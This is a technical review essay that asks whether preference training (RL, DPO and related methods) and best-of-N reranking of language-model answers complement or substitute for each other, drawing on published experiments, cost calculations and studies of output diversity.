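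A second round of ratings also casts doubt on the 9-point ELI5 advantage. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) retested the reranked RL version of GopherCite with the same procedure and the same 121 questions. Raters approved 59% of its answers, down from 66.9%. The study did not retest the reranked SFT system, whose score might have fallen too, but the 8-point drop is nearly as large as the advantage itself.

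The GopherCite team suggest two reasons why RL did badly with reranking on Natural Questions: RL made the sampled answers less varied, as the WebGPT team also suspected of their own model, and the RL training used more ELI5 questions, which favoured ELI5-style answers. The second reason supports using both methods, because it implies that RL's gain can survive reranking on the kind of question RL was trained on.

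Natural Questions also left little room for improvement. Raters approved only 83.5% of the dataset's own reference answers with their supporting passages, and SFT with reranking had already reached 80.0%. That would explain why RL added little, though not why the score fell.

The samples are too small to show that the two datasets differ. With reranking, RL trails SFT by 6 questions out of 115 on Natural Questions and leads it by 11 out of 121 on ELI5. If the ratings in the four cells were independent, each interaction would have a 90% margin of error of about 14 points. The paper's summary, that SFT outperforms RL once both use reranking, fits the Natural Questions results but not the ELI5 results. The team cite WebGPT as having found the same thing, but WebGPT used mostly ELI5 questions.

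Glaese and colleagues make the most direct claim for combining the methods, writing that "RL and reranking are complementary". They built Sparrow, a dialogue agent based on DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Sparrow can search the web and has to follow 23 rules, such as not claiming to have feelings. One type of reward model predicted which reply people would prefer, and another predicted whether the agent had broken a rule. The team used both types of model for RL and for reranking. For reranking, Sparrow wrote eight replies, four without searching and four based on search results, so the choice of reply also determined whether the user saw evidence.

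In the paper's experiments, reranking raised preference rates for the prompted, SFT and RL models alike, but this mainly shows that the selector works. The overall comparison is more useful evidence. Raters preferred replies from RL with reranking most often, and it broke rules least often when people tried to make it do so. RL therefore still improved results when combined with reranking, and a comparison of preference rates alone would miss its effect on rule-breaking.

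Their ratings of supported and plausible replies suggest much more overlap. The SFT model scored 57%, RL 68%, SFT with reranking 76%, and RL with reranking 78%. With reranking, RL's lead fell from 11 points to 2, a gap well within the sampling error. The implied interaction of −9 points is only approximate, because part of the 11-point lead came from reranking. The RL model that scored 68% had already picked the better of two replies to decide whether to search. The SFT model was also an unusually weak baseline on this measure, since the prompted model without fine-tuning scored 70% when it chose for itself whether to search. These percentages include only replies with evidence, and the models provided evidence at different rates.

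### DPO and related training with a separate judge

GopherCite and Sparrow both used RL, while Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, report all four cells for DPO and for their own method, SPPO. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model already trained to follow instructions, which serves as the SFT model here. PairRM, a small model that compares two answers at a time, provided the training signal and also selected the best of 16 answers at test time. A separate judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one written by GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0.

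The DPO model came from the company Snorkel, which had trained it in three rounds. In this kind of iterative DPO, the current model writes several answers to each prompt, and the answers that PairRM scores highest and lowest become the next preference pair. SPPO also trains in rounds, but sets a target for each answer separately. If P is the estimated chance that an answer beats a typical one from the current model, SPPO trains the new model towards

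$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \eta\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where η controls the size of the change. An answer that usually wins should become more probable, and one that usually loses should become less probable, which DPO does not ensure.

The judge tends to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one that adjusts for this.

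| Model | Length-controlled win rate, single answer | Length-controlled win rate, best of 16 | Raw win rate, single answer | Raw win rate, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.11% | 22.45% | 14.72% | 17.94% |
| Snorkel's DPO model | 26.39% | 29.97% | 30.22% | 34.86% |
| SPPO, third round | 28.53% | 32.13% | 31.02% | 34.94% |

DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 9.28 points without reranking and 7.52 points with it, an interaction of −1.76. It raised the raw win rate by 15.50 points without reranking and 16.92 points with it, an interaction of +1.42. SPPO's interactions were similar, at −1.74 with length control and +0.70 without it.

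Answer length probably explains much of the difference between the two measures. PairRM selected slightly shorter answers from the Mistral model, reducing the average from 1,676 characters to 1,529. A judge biased towards longer answers would undervalue those selections, so the raw win rates make reranking look less useful for the untrained model. The same bias would help the DPO model, whose single answers averaged 2,736 characters.

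The positive interactions probably come from measuring in percentage points against a strong opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. In log-odds, the raw interaction for DPO is −0.02, which is practically zero, and the length-controlled one is −0.16. With 805 prompts, an interaction of one or two points is also within sampling error.

Adding DPO to a system that already picked the best of 16 answers produced a much clearer gain, at least 7.5 points of win rate with or without length control. Reranking without DPO captured only 42% of the combined gain with length control and 16% without it. The Stanford student project in the previous section implied 91%, but it used the same reward model to select and score the answers. Here DPO and the selector relied on the same small model, which should have increased their overlap, yet scores from a different judge still showed a benefit from using both.

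This evidence comes from a particularly successful DPO model. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO, and their third-round model had a length-controlled win rate of 22.30%. The Mistral model without preference training did about as well with reranking, at 22.45%. Their table includes reranked results for Snorkel's model and for SPPO but not for this weaker DPO run, so it gives little evidence of how much an average DPO run adds to reranking.

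In machine translation, researchers can also separate the selector from the judge, because they can score one translation with many metrics. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, fine-tuned a T5 model to translate English into German and French. They then trained it further with PPO, using an automatic quality metric as the reward, and tested the supervised and RL models with and without reranking. The reward metrics included COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, and COMET-QE, a version that doesn't need a reference translation.

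They reranked up to 100 candidates in two ways. Ordinary best-of-N picks the candidate that scores highest on a metric such as COMET-QE. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares each candidate with the others and picks the one with the highest average similarity. A translation that resembles many of the other candidates is less likely to contain an unusual mistake.

RL often beat reranking. It also improved scores on every type of metric, including older ones such as BLEU that count overlapping words, while MBR decoding tended to improve only the neural metrics. Combining RL with MBR gave more consistent improvements across metrics than either method alone. This supports the weaker claim, since RL improved aspects of the translations that selection with a neural metric had missed. But gains can be consistent across metrics without being additive, and no human evaluation tested whether people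 would prefer the combined system's translations.

### Revising answers at test time

The argument that a selector needs good candidates assumes that a system can only choose among its first attempts. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, let the model write new ones. Their method, TPO, works as follows:

1. Sample five answers and score them with a reward model.
2. Show the model its best and worst answers, and have it explain the strengths of one and the weaknesses of the other.
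3. Have the model turn this critique into suggestions and write five new answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 once, using the best and worst of all the answers so far, and return the highest-scoring of the 15.

Without the revisions, TPO is ordinary best-of-N. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 prompts from each of three benchmarks, with GPT-4 as the judge. With 15 answers per prompt, TPO beat best-of-30 on 65.2% of prompts and best-of-60 on 57.5%, so revising answers was more effective than sampling more of them.

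A model that can improve its own answers may gain less from preference training. Li and colleagues trained a DPO model from an SFT version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using the same reward model that later guided TPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the SFT model had a win rate of 44.1%, the DPO model 50.4%, and the SFT model with TPO 69.7%. The benchmark results don't include the DPO model with TPO, so the most useful comparison, which would test the SFT model with and without DPO and TPO in all four combinations, is incomplete.

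They did apply TPO to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's preference-trained version. The Instruct model led the SFT model on Arena-Hard by 14.9 points without TPO, but trailed it by 0.2 with TPO on both. On AlpacaEval, its length-controlled lead fell from 9.1 points to 6.1 and its raw lead from 18.1 to 8.0. On the math benchmark MATH-500, which does not depend on a judge's preferences, its lead fell from 4.6 points to 0.4. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of preference training, because the SFT model came from a different developer, the Tülu 3 project, which used different training data.

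TPO still relies on earlier training, because a model must be able to understand a critique and act on it. When Li and colleagues tried it on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model's reward scores fell with each round of revision. They suggest that training such models to write and use critiques might help.

### The results side by side

The table below starts with the experiments in which the SFT model scored lowest. "Trained" means trained with DPO, SPPO or RL, except in the TPO rows, where it means Meta's Instruct model. The first four numerical columns are percentages, and the interactions are calculated from them.

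| Experiment and measure | SFT | Trained | SFT with reranking | Trained with reranking | Interaction (points) | Interaction (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel's DPO, AlpacaEval, raw | 14.7 | 30.2 | 17.9 | 34.9 | +1.4 | −0.02 |
| SPPO, AlpacaEval, raw | 14.7 | 31.0 | 17.9 | 34.9 | +0.7 | −0.06 |
| TPO, AlpacaEval, raw* | 16.8 | 34.9 | 40.5 | 48.5 | −10.1 | −0.65 |
| Snorkel's DPO, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 17.1 | 26.4 | 22.5 | 30.0 | −1.8 | −0.16 |
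| SPPO, AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 17.1 | 28.5 | 22.5 | 32.1 | −1.7 | −0.17 |
| TPO, AlpacaEval, length-controlled* | 27.8 | 36.9 | 33.0 | 39.1 | −3.0 | −0.15 |
| GopherCite, ELI5† | 36.4 | 46.3 | 57.9 | 66.9 | −0.9 | −0.02 |
| TPO, Arena-Hard* | 44.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 | 69.5 | −15.1 | −0.61 |
| GopherCite, Natural Questions | 50.4 | 60.9 | 80.0 | 74.8 | −15.7 | −0.73 |
| Sparrow, supported and plausible‡ | 57 | 68 | 76 | 78 | −9 | −0.36 |
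| TPO, MATH-500* | 61.8 | 66.4 | 71.2 | 71.6 | −4.2 | −0.18 |

\* Revision and selection replaced best-of-N. † SFT used best of 64, and RL used best of 16. ‡ The RL model without full reranking picked the better of two replies.

None of the interactions is positive in log-odds, so there is no good evidence that the two methods make each other more effective. Several are close to zero, as they would be if the gains simply added up. There is more support for the weaker claim that preference training still helps when reranking is used, since the trained model stayed ahead in nine of the eleven rows. However, the rows are far from independent. The four for Snorkel's model and SPPO share a starting model, a selector and a set of prompts, and the four TPO rows compare the same two models.

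The results also roughly fit the prediction that training helps most when good answers are rare. In the seven rows where the SFT model started below 40%, between 33% and 97% of the training gain in log-odds remained after reranking or revision. In the four rows where it started above 44%, no more than 24% remained, and in two of those the trained model fell behind the SFT model. The studies differ in tasks, judges and training methods, so something other than the starting score could explain this. One experiment could test the prediction directly by sorting prompts by how often the SFT model answers them well, then measuring the four cells separately for easy and hard prompts.

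## The case that training and reranking are substitutes that differ in cost

Reranking discards N − 1 of the N answers generated for each query. Preference training could teach the model to write the kind of answer the reranker would select on the first attempt. If it succeeds, the two methods produce the same answers, and a developer can choose between them by cost. Since only reranking adds to the cost of every query, the choice depends mostly on how many queries the system will answer.

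Someone who holds this view can accept much of the evidence for the other two views. Training may add little to a system that already reranks 64 answers, and a system that uses both methods may still be the best one. Unlike the other two, this view holds that training improves quality as much as a certain number of extra samples would, so a developer without a trained model could reach the same quality by sampling more.

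### The composition rule

Suppose training has worked perfectly, so that one answer from the trained model has the same distribution as the best of n answers from the SFT model. Choosing the best of m answers from the trained model with the same selector then gives the same distribution as choosing the best of m × n answers from the SFT model.

To see why, suppose we divide mn answers from the SFT model at random into m groups of n. The selector picks the best answer in each group, then the best of the m winners. The best answer overall wins both rounds, so the grouping doesn't change the outcome. Each group winner is a best-of-n answer, which is exactly what the trained model writes in one attempt.

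Percentiles give the same result. The best of n answers falls below percentile u with probability uⁿ, so the best of m such answers does so with probability

$$(u^n)^m = u^{mn}$$

and this is the formula for the best of mn answers.

The example below reranks 4 answers from a model that already matches the best of 4. The win rates come from the N/(N + 1) formula, so they are based on the selector's own scores and assume no ties.

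| System | Equivalent number of SFT answers | Win rate against one SFT answer | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, one answer | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| SFT, best of 4 | 4 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Trained model, one answer | 4 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Trained model, best of 4 | 16 | 94.1% | 2.77 |

Training adds 30 percentage points without reranking and 14.1 with it, so the interaction is −15.9 points. In log-odds, training adds 1.39 in both cases, and the interaction is zero. Even perfect training would therefore produce a large negative interaction in percentage points here, and such an interaction would not show that either method had gone wrong.

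The rule can also be tested by plotting quality against the logarithm of the number of samples. If the rule holds, the trained model's curve should be the SFT model's curve shifted left by log n.

To reach a 94.1% win rate with reranking, the trained model has to match the whole distribution of reranked answers. A model that always gave the answer at the 80th percentile of the SFT model's range would beat a single SFT answer 80% of the time, just like the best of 4. But all its answers would be the same, so reranking them wouldn't improve the win rate. The win rate of single answers can't distinguish this model from one that would reach 94.1% with reranking.

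### Training on the winners

The most direct way to match best-of-n is to sample n answers to each training prompt, keep the best and fine-tune the model on it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training examples, which here is the best-of-n distribution. However, the method uses only the best answer and discards the other n − 1. When Gui and colleagues tried it with the best of 8, the model improved only marginally.

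If a program can check answers, developers can keep all the correct ones and fine-tune a model on them, which is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared this method with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RL that scores several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers and give a final number. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, wrote 192 answers to each of 100 training prompts.

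When the model sampled its answers at random, fine-tuning on the correct answers raised its average accuracy from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%, depending on the choice of prompts. With greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most likely next token, accuracy hardly changed, from 67.3% before training to between 65.9% and 69.6% afterwards. GRPO reached between 74.3% and 78.8% with greedy decoding.

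One likely problem is that easy prompts produce more correct answers. In the mixed-difficulty set, about a third of the prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. The model therefore spent most of its training on problems it could already solve. Keeping one winner per prompt would give each prompt equal weight. Even the improvement in sampled answers may have little to do with reasoning, because RL that rewarded only proper formatting, whether or not the answer was right, raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%.

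The GRPO results also fit the idea that training and sampling reach the same answers. On 100 test problems, the original model solved 98.0% at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved between 95.7% and 96.7%. Training made correct answers much more common, raising sampled accuracy above 70%, but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve given enough attempts. With only 100 problems, the small fall in that number could easily be chance.

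### Training on best-and-worst pairs

DPO can also learn from the lower-scoring answers. A developer samples N answers, scores them, and pairs the best with one of the others. The target distribution is less obvious, and the result depends on how the developer chooses the rejected answer.

The simplest case uses a separate random answer from the original model. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* proves that the Bradley–Terry loss then learns a reward equal to the log of a ratio: how common an answer is among the winners, divided by how common it is among ordinary answers. For long answers that almost never repeat, this is (N − 1) log u plus a constant. DPO divides the reward by β, so with unlimited data the ideal trained model would multiply each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to

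$$u^{(N-1)/\beta}$$

Best-of-N multiplies the reference model's probability of a response by a factor proportional to u^(N−1), where u is the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower. DPO trained on best-of-N data has the exponent (N−1)/β instead, so the two agree only when β = 1. With N = 4 and β = 0.1, a common setting, DPO's exponent is 30 and its target is the best of 31. A developer who trains on best-of-4 data is not necessarily building a best-of-4 model.

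Developers more often take both answers from the same N samples, usually the best and the worst. The preferred answer then has the higher score in every pair, so a sufficiently flexible model can keep reducing the loss indefinitely by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The pairs contain information about which answers are better, but not about how much more likely they should become. The final distribution depends on when training stops and what the model can learn.

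Gui and colleagues fix the size of the gap. As before, let Δ(y) be the amount by which training raises an answer's log-probability. For a model that matches best-of-n exactly, the average gap between the best and worst of n answers is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(y_{\text{best}}) - \Delta(y_{\text{worst}})\big] = (n-1)\Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\Big)$$

The n − 1 comes from the factor u^(n−1), and the sum is the average difference in log u between the best and worst answers. For n = 4, the gap is 3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 5.5. They use this gap as the target in identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO that penalises the squared distance between the actual gap and a chosen one.

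Like DPO, IPO controls only the relative probability of the two answers, so it can make both less likely. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers.

Their own method, BoNBoN, adds the SFT loss on the winners to prevent this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BoNBoN}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT on winners}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO on pairs}}$$

BoNBoN sets α to 0.005, which gives its two loss terms roughly equal influence. Both terms are lowest at the best-of-n distribution, so they train the model toward the same target. The preference pairs make learning more efficient, and the SFT term keeps good answers likely. BoNBoN came closer to best-of-n than either loss did alone.

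Gui and colleagues report that a BoNBoN dialogue model trained with n = 8 beats the original model about 85% of the time. Perfect imitation of the best of 8 would win 88.9% of the time, and the best of 5 or 6 would win 83% to 86%. Training therefore captured most of the benefit of 8 samples in a single answer, at least as scored by the reward model that also chose the training data. They did not rerank the BoNBoN model's answers, so they did not test whether it had also learned the upper end of the distribution.

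### More samples do not always make a better model

The target for n = 200 is much stronger than the target for n = 5, but a model may not get closer to it. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with DPO on best-and-worst pairs, and increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 did not rise steadily, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct they fell.

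The worst of 200 answers seems to be a poor choice for the rejected answer. Xiao and colleagues kept the best of 200 as the preferred answer and replaced the worst with one scoring about two standard deviations below the average. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the length-controlled win rate from 43.1% to 48.1%. Best-and-worst pairs had given the lowest training loss, so they suspect that the model overfitted to differences that were too easy to learn. In a simpler version, they took the rejected answer from 5 samples and the preferred one from all 200. Performance then generally improved with more samples, with diminishing returns.

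The number of samples used to build the training data does not reliably predict how many samples the trained model will replace. A developer has to measure that by comparing the trained model with the SFT model at several values of N.

Training in rounds can also target a large N, as in BOND (Sessa and colleagues, 2025), which matches best-of-N iteratively. Under the composition rule, if each round taught the model to match the best of 4 of its own current answers, three rounds would reach the best of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 with only 12 samples per training prompt. In practice, each round falls short of perfect imitation, and the selector's mistakes can build up. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, test accuracy was 3.2 percentage points higher than after one round, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO.

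### DPO against best-of-128

The original DPO experiments included an early comparison of one trained answer with many reranked ones. For the dialogue test, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred answers in a public dataset and used the result as the starting point for both methods. DPO trained it further on the preference pairs. The reranking system sampled 128 answers from it and picked one with a reward model trained on the same pairs. GPT-4 then compared each system's answers with the dataset's preferred answers. When each method used its best sampling temperature, a single DPO answer did at least as well as the best of 128.

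In summarisation, DPO also reached a higher maximum win rate than best-of-N. These results helped to establish DPO as a way to get the quality of a reranked model with less compute, but they do not show that reranking needs 128 samples to match DPO. The reranking system's win rate had levelled off by N = 128, so DPO may only have matched what a smaller N could achieve. The models and the judge are also old by now.

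DPO achieved its win rate of about 61% in summarisation at a temperature of 0 (greedy decoding), where sampling again would produce the same summary every time. To add reranking, a developer would first have to raise the temperature, which might make the average summary worse.

### One trained attempt or sixteen untrained ones

*Sequent-Prover* makes a much more recent comparison and counts the tokens each approach uses. Its models translate a problem into a formal language, send it to the automated solver Z3, and use the response to revise their work, for up to ten rounds. The training data came from a separate model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, which attempted each training problem several times. The developers used the 10,785 correct, well-supported attempts for SFT. For DPO, they paired such attempts with ones that had failed or reached the right answer with weak formal support.

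They then tested the 4-billion-parameter model on 180 held-out problems, 30 from each of six benchmarks, before and after both stages of training. The percentages below measure coverage, the share of problems the model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | Coverage before training | Tokens | Coverage after training | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 27,700 | 86.9% | 16,700 |
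| 2 | 78.0% | 55,500 | 92.4% | 33,400 |
| 4 | 84.8% | 110,900 | 94.8% | 66,900 |
| 8 | 88.7% | 221,800 | 96.0% | 133,700 |
| 16 | 91.1% | 443,700 | 96.7% | 267,500 |

One attempt by the trained model solved more problems than four by the untrained model, using less than a sixth of the tokens. Part of the saving came from shorter attempts, since training cut tokens per attempt by 40%. On the full set of 7,254 problems, most of which were easier, one trained attempt and four untrained attempts both had 97.0% coverage.

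By these figures, one trained attempt is worth between four and eight untrained ones. Under the composition rule, two trained attempts should then match 8 to 16 untrained ones, which have coverage of 88.7% to 91.1%. They reached 92.4%. The difference from 91.1% is only about two problems out of 180, so it could be chance. It could also be a real effect of training, because the examples came from another model and could teach methods that the untrained model would rarely or never find by itself.

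Training raised coverage by 21.2 percentage points with a single attempt and by 10.0 with four. In log-odds, the interaction is only −0.06, so the gains are almost additive, as they were in the invented example. But the baseline model had none of the project's SFT, so the comparison gives the combined effect of SFT and DPO.

Coverage also assumes a perfect selector. With a selector that chose at random, the untrained model would stay at 65.7% however many attempts it made. A real selector would do better than that but would probably not reach the 91.1% in the table. The trained model reaches 86.9% without a selector, so comparing 91.1% with 86.9% favours reranking.

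Majority voting avoids the problem by returning the most common answer. A majority vote over four answers from the trained model was about as accurate as one over 16 from the untrained model, and used 6.6 times fewer tokens.

### How much of the saving comes from DPO

A second experiment tests the two stages of training separately on five harder benchmarks, with 200 problems each and four attempts per problem. To check whether DPO did more than extra training would have, the developers also gave one model more SFT, using as much computation as DPO.

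| Model | Average accuracy of one attempt | Coverage with four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% |

DPO raised the accuracy of a single attempt by 1.8 percentage points but coverage over four attempts by only 0.3, as one would expect if training and sampling were substitutes. More SFT raised accuracy by less and reduced coverage by 1.5 points. These differences are small for 1,000 problems, where the standard error of each coverage figure is about 1.4 points.

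The table also limits how many extra attempts DPO could have saved here. Going from one SFT attempt to four raised coverage by 13 points. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so the second must have added at least a third of that gain, or 4.3 points. With a perfect selector, two SFT attempts would solve at least 62.8% of the problems, compared with 60.3% for one DPO attempt. A selector would need to capture less than half of the second attempt's benefit to match DPO.

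Most of the large saving in the first experiment therefore probably came from SFT. This supports the broader idea that training can replace sampling, but gives less reason to believe that the preference stage is the part of training worth doing.

### When training becomes cheaper

Suppose an SFT system that reranks N answers and a trained model that gives one answer reach the same quality. Let c be the cost of writing an SFT answer, s the cost of scoring it, and c′ the cost of writing an answer with the trained model. Each query costs N(c + s) with reranking and c′ with the trained model. If training costs T in total, including data and failed runs, it pays for itself after Q queries, where

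$$Q = \frac{T}{N(c+s) - c'}$$

The *Sequent-Prover* figures give a rough example. The whole project used about 1,000 GPU-hours, including prototyping, generating training examples and training all three model sizes, so the 4-billion-parameter model must have used less. We assume that a GPU handles 10 million tokens an hour and that scoring an attempt takes a tenth as much compute as writing it.

1. The training budget equals at most 1,000 × 10 million = 10 billion tokens.
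2. Four untrained attempts cost 110,900 tokens to write and about 11,100 to score, or 122,000 in total.
3. One trained attempt costs 16,700 tokens, so the saving is about 105,300 tokens per problem.
4. Training pays for itself after at most 10 billion ÷ 105,300, or about 95,000 problems.

A service that received one problem per second would reach the break-even point in a little over a day, while a research group with a few thousand problems would do better to rerank. This estimate depends on the assumed GPU speed. If the GPU handled twice as many tokens an hour, sampling would cost half as much and the break-even point would double.

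Training breaks even after fewer problems when developers want higher quality. In the same example, two trained attempts had slightly higher coverage than 16 untrained ones. With scoring included, using two trained attempts saves about 451,000 tokens per problem, and the break-even point falls to about 22,000 problems. The composition rule implies this more generally. If a trained answer is worth n SFT answers and takes the same compute to write, reranking m trained answers instead of mn SFT answers saves m(n − 1)(c + s) per query, for any m above 1. The saving grows in proportion to m, while the compute used for training stays fixed.

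The cost of creating the training data can set a minimum for the break-even point. If a developer samples and scores N answers for each of P training prompts, this alone costs P × N(c + s), as much as answering P queries with reranking. The trained model therefore has to answer more than P queries before it saves anything compared with best-of-N. Gui and colleagues used 106,754 training dialogues in one experiment and sampled 8 answers for each prompt. At that scale, a service that reranks 8 answers would have to handle more than 100,000 queries just to recover the cost of generating the data. Xiao and colleagues increased the samples from 5 to 200 per prompt, which raises the cost of sampling and scoring by a factor of 40.

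The calculation also assumes that the trained model stays in use long enough. A team that replaces its underlying model every few months may have to pay for preference training each time, but can often keep the same selector. Reranking also lets a developer vary N by query, drawing extra samples only for difficult or important ones. If only one query in ten needs reranking, training saves much less per query on average, so the break-even point rises.

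## Whether preference training removes the variety that reranking needs

Reranking helps only if the samples differ in quality. Preference training can improve a model's typical answer while making its answers more alike. The WebGPT and GopherCite teams both suspected that their RL models had lost variety this way.

Losing variety could do more harm than the overlap described in the previous section. Under the composition rule, a trained model stays ahead of the SFT model at every N, although its lead in average score shrinks. But a model whose answers have become too similar can fall behind the SFT model.

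### A simple calculation

Suppose the rewards of the SFT model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Preference training raises the mean by δ and multiplies the standard deviation, or spread, by s. Let m(N) be the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of N answers then has an average reward of m(N) for the SFT model and δ + s·m(N) for the trained model. The difference is what training adds to a system that reranks:

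$$\delta - (1-s)\,m(N)$$

The table uses δ = 0.4 and s = 0.8. With these values, a single trained answer beats a single SFT answer about 62% of the time, because the difference between their rewards has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.8²) = 1.28.

| N | SFT model's best answer | Trained model's best answer | What training adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 1.223 | +0.19 |
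| 16 | 1.766 | 1.813 | +0.05 |
| 64 | 2.344 | 2.275 | −0.07 |

Training's benefit halves with 4 samples and almost disappears with 16. It reaches zero near N = 27, where m(N) is 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, and is negative for larger N. The interaction, −(1 − s)·m(N), depends on how much spread training removed but not on how much it raised the mean.

These values are only illustrative, and the crossing point is very sensitive to them. If training raised the mean by 0.8 instead of 0.4, the trained model would stay ahead for more than 10,000 samples. If the mean rose by 0.4 but the spread fell to 0.7, the trained model would fall behind at about 7 samples.

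Researchers could test whether training has reduced the spread by measuring its benefit at several values of N and plotting that benefit against m(N). The points should fall on a straight line that slopes down through zero if the spread has shrunk, or on a curve that approaches zero without crossing it if training has only replaced some of the samples.

Better answers do not have to be less varied. The ideal model from the first section multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by exp(r/β), and for normally distributed rewards

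$$e^{-r^2/2}\cdot e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-1/\beta)^2/2}$$

This is a normal distribution with mean 1/β and the same spread as before. Training that reached this ideal would add the same amount at every N.

Perfect imitation of the best of 4 would raise the mean by 1.03 and reduce the standard deviation to 0.70. The resulting model would never fall behind the SFT model, because its best of N is equivalent to the SFT model's best of 4N. The formula wrongly predicts that it would fall behind at roughly 2,000 samples, because the trained model's rewards no longer follow a normal distribution. The trained model still produces the SFT model's best answers, and does so more often. A smaller standard deviation therefore harms reranking only if the top answers have become rarer.

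The calculation also assumes a perfect selector. If the selector's scores contained random errors as large as the SFT model's spread, reranking would gain only 0.71·m(N) for the SFT model and 0.50·m(N) for the trained one. Even so, the crossing point would fall only slightly, from about 27 to about 23.

Finally, s measures variety in reward, not wording. A selector gains nothing by choosing among sixteen differently worded answers of equal quality, but two nearly identical answers can earn different rewards if they differ in one important number. Most studies of variety measure the text, so their results cannot be converted directly into a value of s.

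### How much variety each stage removes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran an early systematic comparison. They trained LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The researchers measured variety in three ways:

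- the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length
- the average difference in meaning, according to a model that converts sentences into vectors
- how often sentences from different summaries contradicted or implied one another, according to another model

The RL model's summaries of a given post were much less varied by the first two measures, while the third showed no meaningful difference. Initial experiments on instruction following found no meaningful differences. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on longer answers, and the RL models also tended to write longer ones. They suggest that SFT may be the better choice for developers who plan to rerank, but they did not test this, because they reranked only the SFT model's answers.

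A more recent paper, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), separates DPO from the stages around it. It measures variety by how well a language model can predict each new answer after reading the previous ones. Variety fell at each step from the base model to SFT, then DPO, then RL, on two sets of prompts and with answers matched for length. The researchers had specified the three comparisons in advance, and all three falls were statistically significant.

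The size of each fall depends heavily on the training data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RL, but with different data. The table shows how much the average difference in meaning between answers changed, as a percentage of the base model's value.

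| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RL | +4 | −5 |
| Left after all stages | 38 | 34 |

Most of the Think version's loss of variety came before any preference training. Its SFT examples came from only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues think this narrow source made its answers alike. The Instruct version learned from a broader mixture and kept more variety through SFT, so there was more for DPO to remove. A third set of models, trained with RL directly from the base model, kept 93% of its variety on average.

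An experiment on DPO and reranking compares the DPO model with the SFT model, so the relevant loss of variety is the loss since SFT. DPO removed about 11% of the variety that remained after SFT in the Think version and 37% in the Instruct version. If the spread in reward fell by the same proportions, which is only a guess, DPO would have to raise the mean reward by about 0.19 in the Think version and 0.66 in the Instruct version to break even at N = 16. DPO could therefore help a reranked system in one version and harm it in the other.

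Two versions of one model are not enough to show that the data caused the difference. The developers also started the Instruct version's SFT from the Think version's SFT model, so the Instruct version's variety partly reflects how much variety a model can regain after earlier training has reduced it.

### When the missing answers were mistakes

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, but a good selector would have rejected those mistakes anyway. Karouzos and colleagues separated this loss from the loss of variety among correct answers by measuring variety again among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, 83% of the lost variety was also missing among the correct answers. The share was 57% to 64% on mathematics, and on two programming benchmarks it was 38% (MBPP) and less than 10% (HumanEval). The rest of the loss came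 from removing errors.

They also measured how much a majority vote over 16 answers improved each model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy and only 0.4 to the Think model's. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a single Think answer was already right 93% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model. The Think model was still well ahead after voting.

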